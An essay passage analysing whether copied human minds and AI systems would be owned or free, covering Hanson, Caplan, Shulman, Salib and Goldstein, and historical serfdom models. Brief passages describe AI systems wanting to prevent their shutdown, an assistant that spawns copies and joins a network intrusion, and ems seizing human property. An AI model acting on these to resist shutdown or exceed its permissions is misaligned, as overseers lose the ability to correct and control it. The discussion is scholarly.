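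In *Oarsman Pay Parable*, Hanson replies that ability is only one of many things a boss cannot see. Most modern jobs require people to notice things and respond sensibly, and angry or frightened workers think less clearly and find quiet ways to do damage.

Hanson had also argued in *The Age of Em* that employers rarely use pain today because it does not motivate people well in advanced jobs. Caplan had a good retort, that free workers would quit if employers hurt them. His example of skilled work under threat is Stalin's nuclear scientists, who built a bomb quickly while fearing execution if they failed. When Hanson objected that forced workers under Stalin and Hitler were not known for high productivity, Caplan answered that the labor camps existed mainly to crush enemies.

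The bomb project is weak evidence because it is hard to know how much fear contributed. Spies had supplied the scientists with American plans, the scientists had privileges that few other Soviet citizens enjoyed, and many sincerely wanted their country to have the weapon. But Caplan is right that studies of workers who can resign reveal little about workers who cannot.

### Choosing minds that need no whip

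In his first review, Caplan asked why most ems would not be copies of the most "robot-like" humans, humble workaholics with little personal life who serve their employers without complaint. He argued that docile slaves are more profitable because owners do not have to spend anything to scare them.

Docility would also make owners safer. Ems in Hanson's scenario live through millennia in one human year. Caplan calculated that even if each generation of ems had only a 0.5 percent chance of seizing humanity's property, the risk to humans would be around 40 percent a year. This implies about 100 generations a year, since 0.995 to the power of 100 is about 0.61. To cut the yearly risk to 1 percent, selection would have to lower the chance per generation to about one in 10,000.

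Slave owners wanted docility too, and they sent defiant people to "breakers". In 1834 Edward Covey, a Maryland farmer known for breaking slaves, whipped Frederick Douglass, then about sixteen, almost weekly for six months. Then Douglass fought back, and Covey never whipped him again. Douglass escaped four years later. Even when a breaker succeeded with one person, he had to start over with the next.

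A planter who found an unusually obedient worker had only that one worker. Children took many years to raise, inherited temperament unreliably, and grew up among people who had good reason to teach them to resist. Breeding people for docility would have taken many generations, longer than any planter could wait for a return. An operator would need to find a suitable mind only once and could then copy it. If a copy resisted, the operator could delete it, start another from an earlier saved state, and try something else.

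### Workers who want to serve

Owners might never need force if they could choose willing enough minds to copy. In *Superintelligence*, Nick Bostrom doubts that much depends on whether working copies are slaves or free laborers, partly because both would end up with bare subsistence. He expects investors to copy people who willingly work for subsistence and would perhaps even give any surplus back to their owners. In his example, a typical worker wakes up well rested and eager to start, remembering graduating at the top of the class, a pleasant holiday and a rousing speech. The worker will cease to exist that evening but is not very troubled by this, because investors would not have copied anyone who was.

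In the online discussion *Superintelligence 18*, a participant who appears to be Hanson called the idea of selecting people who would donate everything to an employer fanciful, since workers near subsistence have almost nothing to give. Another participant thought compliant people would be easy to find, because some egoists don't identify with their copies and would agree to be copied with few assurances about how the copies would be treated. Such an egoist would be a bad choice, because each copy would be as selfish as the original and would find that it was now the one being sold.

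Willing workers might not be happy. Bostrom points out that operators could adjust mood directly, with the digital equivalent of drugs or neurosurgery, and would choose whichever mood got the most work done. That could be joyful eagerness or an anxious fixation on avoiding mistakes.

A copy that truly wants the job is not coerced in the ordinary sense. Bales (2024), in *Against Willing Servitude*, argues that people would still have moral reason not to create such workers, even if they were happy and could leave at any time. He compares them to a wife who buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants. Her devotion is sincere, but she hardly governs her own life. Bales is describing servants who want nothing except to serve. A copied human would have other desires, such as for a marriage or a religion, and human desires change. Legal title gains an owner little while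 a worker is glad to stay, but a great deal when that worker asks to leave.

### Groups of loyal copies

An operator could keep copies loyal by replacing each one before experience changes its values. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes groups of related copies whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. To build such a group, someone saves a mind, runs copies of it through psychological tests and staged situations, and inspects the software directly. If the copies prove loyal, every later copy started from that saved state will be loyal when it wakes. Each copy works for a short time, accepts deletion, and is replaced by a fresh one.

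People do their best work for only part of the day, so always starting copies at their peak and deleting them soon afterward might multiply their output severalfold on short tasks. Copies who feared deletion would try to escape, but members of a loyal group would accept it. Once competition had pushed wages down to subsistence, even a modest advantage would let loyal groups outbid everyone else for hardware. Shulman therefore expects them to dominate an unregulated market, and countries that ban them to fall behind those that do not.

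It is uncertain whether enough people would accept deletion. Shulman cites a survey of philosophers about a teletransporter that destroys a person's body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. Slightly more than a third thought the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. Believing that the person survives in a thought experiment is much easier than agreeing to be deleted at the end of a workday, but an operator would need only a few people who could do both.

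Shulman's argument doesn't require an owner, since a group could be a family of copies working for themselves. But an operator could use the same tests to find copies loyal to a company, who would make excellent guards. Shulman notes that copies of a single saved mind could staff a police force with one officer for every resident, and that the force could protect either a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny.

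In *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson replies that organizations enforce shared values fairly well in small teams but much less well at large scales. He argues that evolution has long pushed human minds toward loyal teamwork, so pushing further would probably reduce something else, such as mental agility. Repeatedly restarting from one saved mind would also discard what copies had learned in different jobs. Property and contracts could provide most of the gains, since a copy could agree to a short life before it began. Finding people who would accept such a deal takes much less selection than finding people devoted to a group.

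These are good reasons to doubt that loyal groups would take over the world, but weaker reasons to doubt that a company could staff an office with them. Hanson himself expects the workers doing a given range of tasks to be copies of one intensely trained em and to coordinate easily as a result, and an owner who wants a thousand obedient bookkeepers needs little more than that.

### What slave prices can show

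In a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson looked for evidence on docility in the prices of enslaved people in the American South. He reported that buyers paid more for men, artisans, people with lighter skin, and anyone sold with a guarantee against illness or running away. They paid less for older people, people from distant parts of the country, and people whose owners sold them voluntarily. Hanson concluded that the literature on choosing slaves put little emphasis on docility, which differs from his statement earlier in the post that he had found no data on slaves and docility.

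Some of the prices he lists may reflect docility indirectly. Buyers paid for a promise that a person would not run away, which is a form of disobedience. They also paid less for people whose owners had chosen to sell them, perhaps because they suspected sellers of getting rid of troublemakers, although hidden illness would explain the discount equally well.

The larger difficulty is that buyers will pay only for what they can check. Temperament was hard to judge at an auction, where both the seller and the person being sold had reasons to misrepresent it. Most of the people for sale presumably wanted to be free, and they were ordinarily made to obey with whips and patrols. Prices can therefore indicate what buyers paid for small, doubtful differences in temperament, but not what they would have paid for a proven willing worker whom they could duplicate, because nobody had one to sell. The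 premium for artisans is firmer evidence, and it favors Hanson, because it shows that owners valued skills they could not instill by beatings alone.

### What docility costs

Hanson's better argument is that we have to judge a trait by its overall effect. Height helps workers reach high shelves but makes it harder for them to fit into small tunnels. Workers who never question orders have some advantages, but they seem poorly suited to jobs that require initiative, creativity or persuading others. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson adds that the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots, and that he found no research on productivity suggesting otherwise.

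Caplan checked five random pages of *The Age of Em* and judged them about 80 percent wrong. Hanson counted 12 real disagreements among 19 claims, or 63 percent, and traced half of them to Caplan's belief that ems would be robot-like.

Hanson also points out that psychologists class docility under passivity, which correlates most strongly with neuroticism, and that neurotic people tend to be less productive. That is a reason to expect the average docile person to be a mediocre worker. But an operator would need only one docile, calm and brilliant accountant to copy, if such a person exists and somebody has scanned them.

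Some owners might also value submission for its own sake. Hanson briefly considers the possibility that a passion for dominating others would lead humans to make ems extremely docile, even if that reduced output. Caplan considers the idea unnecessary, but history gives it some support. Hanson had played down the role of sex in American slavery by citing an estimate that white men fathered only 1 to 2 percent of enslaved babies. Hansen replied that in interviews conducted by African Americans, as many as 10 percent of formerly enslaved people said their father was white. Sexual abuse on that scale is hard to explain as an attempt to increase output.

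The higher the free wage, the more output an owner could give up in exchange for docility. Near subsistence, where a free copy earns $10.10 and costs $10 to run, a docile copy that needed no supervision would leave its owner ten cents at full output. If docility lowered its output by more than 1 percent, hiring a free copy would be better. In the early years, when a human accountant earns $80,000 and a copy costs $10,000 to run, a docile copy could do an eighth of a free accountant's work and its owner would still break even.

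## The view that unfree copies would make an economy poorer

Hanson and Caplan disagree about what an owner would gain from unfree copies. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, focus on the losses to others. In Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing*, the short version of a longer academic article, they accept that slavery and serfdom were often immensely profitable. But they argue that owners got rich in ways that made everyone else poorer, and that the profits helped keep the system going. Their historical evidence includes Markevich and Zhuravskaya's estimate that output rose substantially after Russia abolished serfdom.

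Salib and Goldstein write about AI systems, not copied humans. By "AGI" they mean a system with human-level intelligence that can plan over long periods and sometimes pursues goals people do not want. Under current law, a company would own such a system, keep whatever it earned, and be able to delete it for refusing to work. They conclude that an AGI economy would run on unfree labor by default. They propose giving AGIs the right to own property, make contracts, and sue anyone who harms or threatens them.

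The assumption that workers have their own goals is safer for emulations than for trained AIs. A copied accountant would want whatever she wanted just before the scan, such as to see her children. An AI company might train a more compliant accountant from scratch, but an operator of emulations would have to choose among the people who had been scanned.

### What the economy would lose

An unfree worker has little reason to do more than the minimum, because the owner takes anything extra. Suppose that in the early years of Hanson's scenario, a free copy of the accountant would do $80,000 of work a year, while an owned copy does only $60,000. The owned copy costs $10,000 to run and $5,000 to supervise, so the owner clears $45,000. The free copy would clear $70,000 after running costs. Owning the accountant is very profitable, but it makes the economy $25,000 a year poorer.

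The accountant bears almost all of that loss, since clients pay roughly the same for bookkeeping either way. Weak effort therefore makes outsiders only slightly poorer.

Lost innovation would hurt outsiders much more, because inventors usually capture only a small part of the value of their inventions. Salib and Goldstein argue that unfree workers have little reason to invent things their owners will take. Owners may also resist other people's inventions. Salib and Goldstein say American slaveholders opposed technology that would have greatly reduced the demand for labor. They also say economic models predict modest growth if AI systems invent little, and explosive growth if the systems do research, especially on AI itself.

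But many free engineers also sign their inventions over to an employer, and they still invent things for salary, promotion or love of the work. An operator could look for a physicist to copy who would do physics without pay. Operators would also have less reason than planters to fear labor-saving machines. A planter's wealth was largely in enslaved people, whose price such machines would lower. An operator who can copy workers almost for free has little money tied up in any of them, unless its business depends largely on renting out one valuable template.

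Misallocation means talented people end up in the wrong jobs. Free workers tend to move toward higher pay, which is usually where their work is most valuable. Salib and Goldstein doubt OpenAI would let its best models do research for a competitor like Anthropic, and they worry that "AGI Einsteins" might end up as customer service chatbots.

This problem is much smaller for copies. A gifted child whom a planter sent to the cotton fields could not become a mathematician, but an operator can run copies of the same physicist in a laboratory and a call center at once. Operators could also rent copies to the highest bidder, as slaveholders did, and learn from the bids where a skill is most valuable. They might still refuse to supply copies to rivals.

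The last mechanism is the lack of legal accountability. Courts shape behavior by enforcing contracts and awarding damages, and neither works directly on a worker with no legal standing. Copying makes accountability even harder. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib 2026) illustrates this with a story about an AI assistant that offers to speed up its user's internet connection. When the user taps "Yes", it starts 17 copies of itself and consults several other companies' systems. Three months later the FBI arrives to ask about a defense contractor's network. Some of the systems involved no longer exist, and nobody can say which one approved the intrusion. Copies of a human network engineer would cause the same problem, since they would all remember the same life and the one responsible might have been deleted the same day.

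Arbel and colleagues propose the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, sign contracts and pay damages. It could act only through a secure digital certificate, so investigators could trace every action to an owner. The AI managers would have good reason to choose carefully who uses the certificate, because a bad choice could deprive them of the money and computing power they need for their own goals.

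An A-corp could work for copies too, but it would not require freeing them. Roman law had a similar arrangement. An owner who gave an enslaved man a fund to trade with was liable for the man's business debts up to the value of the fund. An economy could therefore solve much of the accountability problem while keeping its workers unfree.

### Whether force could replace wages

Salib and Goldstein give four reasons why monitoring and punishment would be a poor substitute for wages and rights. They expect AGIs to be harder and more expensive to watch and punish than humans. The companies doing the punishing would have incentives to depart from the best policy. Nobody could collect the scattered information needed to put each worker in the right job. And without rights, punishment would be hard to make proportionate or credible, which would weaken legal accountability.

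The claim about punishment is most convincing for AI systems. Salib and Goldstein (2026) point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that a company whose system shares 40 percent of the company's goals would rather have one that shares 80 percent. The first system can therefore expect its owner to shut it down anyway, so further threats add little. Copied humans would be easier to frighten, because everyone knows what hurts a human being. But an operator who deleted every copy at the end of each day would face a similar problem, since a copy who dreaded deletion and already expected it would have little left to lose.

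Monitoring copies could be much cheaper than Salib and Goldstein expect for AGIs. As Caplan argues, an operator could test a few copies and require the same performance from the rest. For routine work, this might recover most of the lost effort.

Force would work much less well for research, because nobody knows what a chemist should have discovered by a given date. An operator could give a thousand copies of her the same problem and punish the 999 who failed, but they might just have been unlucky. Even a complete recording of a copy's brain activity would not necessarily show whether it was holding back a good idea. Force would probably work worst for innovation, where outsiders also have the most to lose.

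### Paying copies without freeing them

Owners can also reward workers they own. Slaveholders sometimes paid cash or let people buy their freedom, and an operator could promise a copy a bonus or a long retirement at slow speed. If copies believed such promises, owners could get much of the benefit of paying wages without giving up ownership.

Copies would have good reason not to believe promises of reward. Suppose a copy would do an extra $50 of work in return for $20. Its owner would gain $30 by keeping the promise and $50 by breaking it. An enslaved man could ask his neighbors whether his owner had kept such promises before. But a copy's owner could cheat it, delete it, and make the same promise to a new copy started from an earlier saved state, with no memory of the broken promise. A shrewd copy would expect this and do only the minimum.

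This is a strong argument for contract rights, although operators might find other ways to make their promises credible. They could deposit the money with an outsider in advance, which would give the copy something close to an enforceable contract. Some rewards might also be so cheap that operators would have little reason to withhold them. On the earlier numbers, slow retirement costs about 20 cents, so an operator who got $50 of extra work by promising it would save almost nothing by breaking the promise.

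### Growth against distribution

Salib and Goldstein accept that AIs with rights would keep resources that would otherwise go to people. In their example, free AIs end up consuming half of all output. But if freedom also makes the economy grow faster, output will eventually be more than double what it would have been with unfree labor, and the half left for people will be worth more than the whole would have been.

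How long this takes depends on the growth rates. Suppose the economy grows 4 percent a year with unfree workers and 5 percent with free ones, starting from an output of 100. In year t, everyone except the workers gets 100 × 1.04^t without rights and 50 × 1.05^t with them. The two amounts are equal when

(1.05/1.04)^t = 2, so t = ln 2 / ln(1.05/1.04) ≈ 72 years

After 50 years, everyone else would have more if the workers were unfree (711) than if they were free (573). After 100 years, they would have less if the workers were unfree (5,050) than if they were free (6,575).

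Most adults alive when the workers were freed would die before freeing them paid off. Investors would be even less willing to wait. At an interest rate of 8 percent, the rate in the earlier slave-price example, everyone else's future income is worth a third less today if the workers are free. Freeing them raises that value only if the interest rate is below 6 percent.

The result is very sensitive to the assumptions:

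| Growth with unfree workers | Growth with free workers | Free workers' share of output | Years until everyone else breaks even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 5% | 10% | 11 |
| 4% | 5% | 50% | 72 |
| 4% | 5% | 90% | 241 |
| 4% | 10% | 50% | 12 |
| 4% | 4%, after a one-time 30% jump in output | 50% | never |

Better effort and better job matching mostly raise output once. If output jumps from 100 to 130 and the workers take half, everyone else gets 65 and never catches up. The argument therefore depends on a lasting increase in growth, which would have to come mainly from innovation or faster investment.

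*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo 2025) gives some reason to doubt both the faster growth and the half share. In its model, computers can do all economically valuable work, and growth comes from adding computing power. Wages approach the cost of the computing power needed to reproduce the work, and labor's share of income approaches zero. In such an economy, rights would speed up growth only if they led to more hardware or better use of it. Free copies who rented their hardware would receive much less than half of output, because most of the income would go to the hardware's owners.

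Low wages would make it cheaper to free copies, as well as less profitable to own them. Unfree copies need hardware and power too, so freeing them costs everyone else only what free copies earn above their running cost. Suppose running costs take 50 of every 100 of output and free copies earn 10 percent more than that, or 55. Everyone else then gets 45 instead of 50. If output grows 5 percent a year with free copies and 4 percent with unfree ones, everyone else's annual income catches up after about 11 years.

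"Everyone else" also includes both owners and people who own no copies. If a few companies owned all the copies and kept the profits, most people would lose little when the copies were freed and would start to gain as soon as growth sped up. Salib and Goldstein suggest compensating AI companies with a share of their creations' earnings, and taxing large fortunes whether humans or AIs hold them. A copy who paid such a share could sue, but would otherwise live somewhat like the enslaved people in southern cities who paid their owners part of their earnings.

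The calculation also leaves out the workers' own gains. Salib and Goldstein can ignore these because their case for AI rights does not depend on AIs being conscious. But if copies are people, the half of output that goes to them is not a loss, and the benefits begin the day they are freed.

### How a harmful system can last

Suppose unfree labor brings 1,000 owners $10 million a year each and costs 100 million other people $200 a year each. The other people lose $20 billion in total so that the owners can gain $10 billion. An owner could sensibly spend millions on lobbying, while hardly anyone else would give up a week's pay to oppose it. Windfall Trust similarly argues that unfree labor persisted because its costs were large but scattered, while a small group benefited.

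In principle, people could pay the owners to stop. In 1833 the British Parliament voted £20 million, about 40 percent of the government's yearly spending, to compensate slaveholders in the colonies. The people they had enslaved got no compensation, and most had to keep working for their former owners for several years as "apprentices".

The copied accountant could also try to buy her freedom, since she would clear $70,000 a year if free and her owner makes only $45,000 from her. But she could not make a binding offer unless she already had the legal right to own money and sign contracts.

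Matthew Barnett is more hopeful about bargaining, although his *AI welfare vs. AI rights* (2025) describes the default legal status of AIs as functionally equivalent to slavery. He argues that large countries often trade with small ones instead of invading them, and that this depends more on institutions and incentives than on moral values. He adds that AIs, unlike animals, could negotiate and make agreements. A commenter objected that North American slaveholders could also negotiate with the people they enslaved. That is a good reply to the point about communication, but it supports Barnett's point about institutions, because southern courts generally would not enforce an agreement between an owner and a slave.

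Fear of conflict might persuade people who would not act over $200 a year. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein model humans and AGIs as being in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does best by striking first although both would be better off at peace. Companies want to shut down systems with the wrong goals, and the systems want to prevent it. Salib and Goldstein argue that a law that only protected AGIs from mistreatment would not fix this, because humans could not credibly promise to keep it as AGIs became more capable. Contract rights would let the two sides trade repeatedly, for example computing power for a new medicine, and this would make peace worth more to both as long as each had something to sell.

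This argument applies to copied humans who resent being owned, but much less to the docile copies Caplan expects. If owners chose their workers well, neither they nor anyone else would have much to fear from a revolt.

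## Does scarce labor lead to slavery?

Hanson's case for free copies depends on Domar's account of the history, which many economic historians think is wrong. Domar checked several countries himself and concluded that "the job is not for the amateur."

### Domar's own cases

Russia fits the scarce-labor theory best, and the main evidence is the timing. Before the mid-1400s Moscow fought few foreign wars. Its lands were also crowded, because they were safer than anywhere nearby, so landowners could live on rents from free peasants. But between 1492 and 1595 Moscow spent 50 years at war with Poland-Lithuania and Sweden, and Ivan the Terrible reportedly had more than 300,000 men under arms. From 1552 the conquest of the Volga opened up better soil, and peasants left the center in large numbers to escape taxes, Crimean raids and Ivan's terror. Serfdom was complete about a century after the conquest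 began.

Serfdom in Russia had causes besides scarce labor. Tax officials wanted peasants to stay put because villages owed their taxes jointly, so every family that left raised the bill for the rest. The great magnates could outbid ordinary landowners for peasants and therefore defended their right to move, but the magnates lost much of their power under Ivan and in the civil wars that followed. So even in Domar's best case, political power shifted while labor was becoming scarce.

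Some other cases also fit Domar's hypothesis. The late Roman Empire lost population and tied people to the land. Western Europe had filled up by the late 1200s, when serfdom was declining there. The American South fits so easily that Domar wondered whether it needed a hypothesis at all, though he could not explain why the North, which also had plenty of land, used few slaves. Poland-Lithuania is less clear. Its peasants moved into the empty Ukraine and were serfs by the end of the 1500s, but Domar could not establish whether the migration or the serfdom came first, and according to one of his main sources, peasants moved because serfdom was getting worse.

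England after the Black Death does not fit Domar's hypothesis. The plague arrived in 1348 and left far more land for each survivor, so landlords had a strong reason to bring serfdom back, but serfdom continued to fade. Domar admitted that his hypothesis was "of little value" here and suggested a political explanation. The plague probably hit some estates much harder than others. Landlords who had lost most of their peasants wanted to be free to hire peasants from other estates, while those who had lost few wanted to stop them, so landlords could not agree on what to ask of the king.

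Domar also considered an explanation based on sheep farming, which needs a lot of land and few workers. If landlords had switched from grain to wool, the peasants' deaths would have left them less short of labor. But English wool exports fell from 12 million pounds in 1350 to 8.7 million in 1400, and he dropped the idea.

### Nieboer, Postan and Brenner

Domar had taught his hypothesis for over a decade before he found that the Dutch scholar Herman Nieboer had published it in 1900. Nieboer's *Slavery as an Industrial System* tested it against a large body of anthropological and historical data. He concluded that slavery and serfdom exist only among peoples with "open resources", meaning land or some other means of support that is free to take.

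Domar thought this claimed too much, given the free farmers of the American North. In a note, Nieboer excluded simple societies of hunters and fishers from his rule. He also ignored the role of government. The word "only" is also a problem, because bonded labor has lasted into modern times in crowded parts of South Asia.

The historian Michael Postan read the English evidence in the opposite way, as showing that scarce labor frees people. *Was Domar Right?* (Klein, Ogilvie and Edwards, 2021) summarizes his argument. As England's population grew in the 1100s and 1200s, lords could demand more from their serfs, who had nowhere better to go. The plague then left farms vacant and town workshops short of workers, so serfs could leave and lords had to offer better terms.

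In 1976 Robert Brenner rejected both accounts. The plague had raised the amount of land per person across Europe, yet serfdom declined in some countries and tightened in others. A change that occurred everywhere could not explain opposite results, so Brenner concluded that the outcome depended on class struggle. He also dismissed the idea that serfdom was a fair exchange of work for protection. *Freedom, Servitude and Voluntary Labor* (Conning and Kevane, 2005) reports that he compared the lords' services to a protection racket.

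Domar claimed that scarce labor gives employers more to gain from force, but that serfdom also requires a government willing to tie peasants down. Brenner's objection shows that scarcity does not always bring serfdom, which is consistent with Domar's claim. Comparing England with Poland is a poor test of that claim because the two differed in so many other ways. A fairer test would compare places that had the same laws but different amounts of land per worker.

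### Serf villages in Bohemia

Klein and colleagues found such places in Bohemia, now part of the Czech Republic. They used a 1757 tax register's records of land, households and forced labor for 11,336 villages, over 95 percent of the total. An average village had about 13 households and owed its lord 27 days of human work a week, or about two days per household. Many households also had to send oxen or horses.

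In most economies this comparison would mean little, because people move to wherever land is plentiful and employers are lenient. But Bohemian serfs needed their lord's permission even to move to another village on the same estate, and the law forbade them to split or merge holdings. A village's founding charter had fixed the number of farms, often centuries earlier, and the number rarely changed much.

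The study compares villages while allowing for differences between estates. Klein and colleagues worried that some unrecorded feature of a village in 1757, such as the kind of work its lord needed, might affect both its land per household and its forced labor. For 5,199 villages, they therefore also used a register from 1654, relying on the differences in land per household that could be predicted from it. They counted farms emptied by the Thirty Years War as still occupied.

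Villages with more land per household owed more forced labor. In nearly 95 percent of the matched villages, 10 percent more land per household went with more than 5 percent more combined work by people and animals. For human work alone, the increase was never more than 4 percent, and it fell to zero in the villages with the most land. Klein and colleagues call the overall effect "not huge, but nor was it trivial." They suggest that animal work responded more strongly because a lord can easily see whether a team of oxen has turned up.

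This supports a modest part of Domar's hypothesis. Where the law already lets landlords force people to work, landlords demand more forced labor when land is plentiful. But this doesn't explain why Bohemia had such laws in 1757 and England did not.

Rent may also explain the pattern. Bohemian lords set forced labor according to the size of a family's holding, and only full peasant farms had to supply animals. Requiring more work from families with more land is a form of rent, and it would produce a similar pattern even if lords never considered the scarcity of labor.

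The study also measured how close each village was to different kinds of towns, since a nearby town might give serfs somewhere to go. Towns made almost no difference. The only clear association was that serfs owed more labor when they lived near larger market towns outside their own estate, perhaps because the lord could sell more there. Klein (2018), in *Understanding the rise and fall of serf labour*, takes the weak influence of towns as support for the idea that serfdom lasted in Eastern Europe partly because serfs had so few alternatives. That may be right, but Bohemia is a poor place to test it, because no town there except Prague had more than about 8,000 people.

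### Plagues in Estonia

Raster (2023), in *Contagious coercion*, avoids the problem of rent. Estonian landlords recorded how many days of work each serf household owed, and Raster divided those days by the amount of land the household held. A household that held twice as much land as another and owed twice as much work therefore counts as equally coerced.

The changes in labor scarcity come from three plagues. The worst, in 1710–12, cut Estonia's population from about 400,000 to 170,000. Some manors lost nobody and others lost everyone, and contemporaries could not understand why neighboring manors fared so differently. Within counties, Raster found no systematic relationship between deaths and population density, roads, soil, livestock or earlier work demands.

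After that plague, landlords demanded more labor from the survivors. The average demand was 27.5 days a week for each haken, a unit of about six hectares. A typical family had half a haken or less, so it might owe 14 days a week, enough to occupy two people full time. Where a manor's population loss was one standard deviation larger, the demand was about two days higher. When Raster counts only the population loss that recorded plague deaths can explain, the increase is about five days, with a margin of error from almost zero to about ten.

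The plagues of 1601–6 and 1657 had much smaller effects, about a quarter of a day and half a day respectively. Raster also finds that scarcity increased forced labor more where serfs had fewer alternatives. Most Estonians had hardly any alternatives, because the German-speaking landlords controlled access to the towns and cooperated in returning runaways. When former serfs could move legally, they went to manors that demanded on average about two fewer days per haken.

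Bohemia and Estonia are fairly good evidence for Domar in places where workers could not leave, and England remains good evidence for Postan. A theory needs to explain both results.

### What an employer gains from guns

Acemoglu and Wolitzky address this question with the model that also shows that coercion makes the employer and worker poorer in total. An employer has one worker and one project. A successful project yields x units of output that sell for a price P each, and a failed one yields nothing. The worker's effort, a, is the project's chance of success, so an effort of 0.6 means a 60 percent chance. Effort costs the worker c(a), which rises faster and faster as a approaches 1. The employer sees whether the project succeeded but not how hard the worker tried.

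The employer chooses the amount of guns, g, together with a wage and a punishment for each result. Guns cost ηχ(g), where η is high if the law or the available technology makes coercion expensive. A worker who turns down the job gets the outside option, ū, minus g.

Paying for failure or punishing success would waste money, so the best contract has a wage w after success and a punishment p after failure. The employer's problem is to maximize

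a(Px − w) − ηχ(g)

subject to two conditions:

- a × w − (1 − a) × p − c(a) ≥ ū − g, so that the worker accepts
- w + p = c′(a), so that the worker chooses effort a

Here c′(a) is the cost to the worker of trying slightly harder. Solving the two conditions for the wage gives

w = (1 − a)c′(a) + c(a) + ū − g

One more unit of guns therefore lowers the wage by exactly one. But the employer pays the wage only when the project succeeds, which happens with probability a, so the expected saving is a. The employer keeps buying guns until the next one costs as much as it saves:

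ηχ′(g) = a

This first-order condition explains why coercion and effort rise together. A unit of guns saves the employer 0.3 on average if the worker succeeds 30 percent of the time, and 0.9 if the worker succeeds 90 percent of the time. Guns also reduce what the employer pays for each success, so the employer wants more successes.

Surprisingly, the employer in the model uses fewer guns when the worker has a better outside option. A better option raises the wage the employer must pay for success, so the employer settles for less effort. The worker then succeeds less often, so the employer pays that wage less often and saves less by using guns to reduce it.

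This argument depends on employers being unable to see effort directly. Acemoglu and Wolitzky note that if employers could dictate how hard people worked, the amount of coercion would not depend on the price of output or the outside option. The argument also depends on employers not competing to attract workers in the first place, which fits serfs and captives better than most employees.

### Why scarcity can go either way

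Domar's free wage combines two effects of scarce labor that this model separates. Having fewer workers reduces output, which raises its price P and makes each success worth more. Employers then want more effort and buy more guns, as Domar expected. But having fewer workers also raises what people earn outside the coercive part of the economy, say in a town or on a vacant farm. That raises ū, which reduces coercion, as Postan expected.

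Effort and guns depend on the difference between the value of a worker's output (Px) and what the worker could get elsewhere (ū). Scarcity therefore increases coercion if it raises Px by more than it raises ū, and decreases coercion otherwise.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky use the rule to answer Brenner. In Western Europe, the plague probably improved serfs' outside options a lot, since they could get to towns. In Eastern Europe, towns were few and weak, and populations fell while Western demand kept the price of Eastern grain high. This explanation is plausible and fits the Estonian evidence. But Acemoglu and Wolitzky did not measure either effect, and Klein and colleagues say the data needed to compare countries this way do not survive.

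The model also allows for a worker who escapes one coercive employer only to meet another. If that happens with probability γ, the outside option is

ū = ũ − γ/(1 − γ) × G

where ũ is the wage in free employment and G is the average amount of guns that employers use. If half of runaways end up with another coercive employer, the formula subtracts G once. If nine in ten do, it subtracts G nine times. Each employer's guns thus make every other employer's workers easier to hold.

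In an extension of the model, plentiful labor makes coercion more profitable. Suppose employers have to buy guns before they know whether they will find a worker. If only half of them find one, half the guns go to waste, which has the same effect as doubling the price of a gun. When there are more workers, fewer guns are wasted. This matches earlier work by Acemoglu and two other colleagues, who found that Europeans were more likely to set up coercive institutions in colonies that already had dense populations.

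Employers can also worsen the outside option together, without enslaving anyone. In Conning and Kevane's example, two landlords own 80 percent of the land and 80 peasant families share the rest. If the landlords compete for tenants and workers, each earns 19. If they divide up the families and agree not to hire each other's, a family that refuses its landlord's terms has only its own small plot to live on. By the set-up of the example, each landlord's income then rises to about 26. (Conning and Kevane give 32.65, but they calculate it with only half the land that each family is supposed to own.)

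Enslaving half the families would earn landlords less than free labor unless land was fairly plentiful. Enslaved families stop running their own farms, so their farming skill goes to waste and land rents fall. With Conning and Kevane's numbers, slavery pays landlords better than free labor only when there are more than about 1.25 units of land per worker, even if guards cost nothing.

### Applying the model to copies

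Copying would change all the main terms of the model. Operators could start as many copies as they had hardware for, which would lower the price of what copies produce and so weaken coercion. Copies' outside option would also fall, which would strengthen coercion. A runaway serf could look for a town or a vacant farm, but a copy cannot run without hardware, and whoever supplies the hardware becomes its new operator. In the model's terms, γ would be close to 1. Finally, operators would spend little on coercion (the model's "guns"), because they can confine a copy by not connecting it to anything, and software written to confine one copy will confine a million.

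A numerical case shows how these changes combine. Let the cost of effort be −10 × ln(1 − a) and the cost of guns 0.05g². The first-order condition becomes 0.1g = a, so the employer always buys guns equal to ten times the worker's effort. The best effort then solves

Px − ū − 10 + g = 10 × [a/(1 − a) − ln(1 − a)]

Suppose a human worker's success is worth 40 and the worker's outside option is 10, in arbitrary units. A copy's outside option is being switched off, which is valued here at zero.

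| Case | Value of success (Px) | Outside option (ū) | Effort (a) | Guns (g) | Worker's payoff (ū − g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human workers | 40 | 10 | 62% | 6.2 | 3.8 |
| First copies, prices unchanged | 40 | 0 | 71% | 7.1 | −7.1 |
| Prices fall a little | 35 | 0 | 67% | 6.7 | −6.7 |
| Prices fall a lot | 25 | 0 | 55% | 5.5 | −5.5 |
| Prices fall a lot, guns cost a quarter less | 25 | 0 | 58% | 7.8 | −7.8 |
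| Prices collapse | 15 | 0 | 31% | 3.1 | −3.1 |

Copies face more coercion than the human workers did as long as the value of a success stays above 30. At 30, that value has fallen by 10, as much as the outside option has, and guns are back at 6.2. Below 30, copies face less coercion than the human workers did, unless guns have become cheaper. Cutting the cost of guns by a quarter more than offsets a fall in value from 40 to 25.

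Workers can face less coercion and still be worse off. When the value of a success is 25, operators use fewer guns than the human workers' employer did, yet the copies, which unlike the humans have nowhere else to go, do far worse. Their payoff is negative, meaning that a copy would rather be switched off than work on these terms. A copy works only because the operator has made refusing worse than being switched off, presumably by threatening pain.

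The outside option could disappear on the day the first copy starts, but prices would fall only as copies multiplied, so coercion would be worst early on and ease later if nothing else changed. If operators added copies until a success was worth barely more than the 10 needed to compensate a worker for the first bit of effort in this example, effort and guns would both shrink toward zero. Hanson reaches the same conclusion by a different argument. Caplan's forecast looks more plausible if something stops prices from falling that far.

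A company with a monopoly on an unusually able chemist's template would limit the number of copies to keep the price of her work high, and in this model a higher price leads to more coercion. A shortage of hardware would have the same effect, as would very elastic demand, which would let operators sell far more work at only slightly lower prices.

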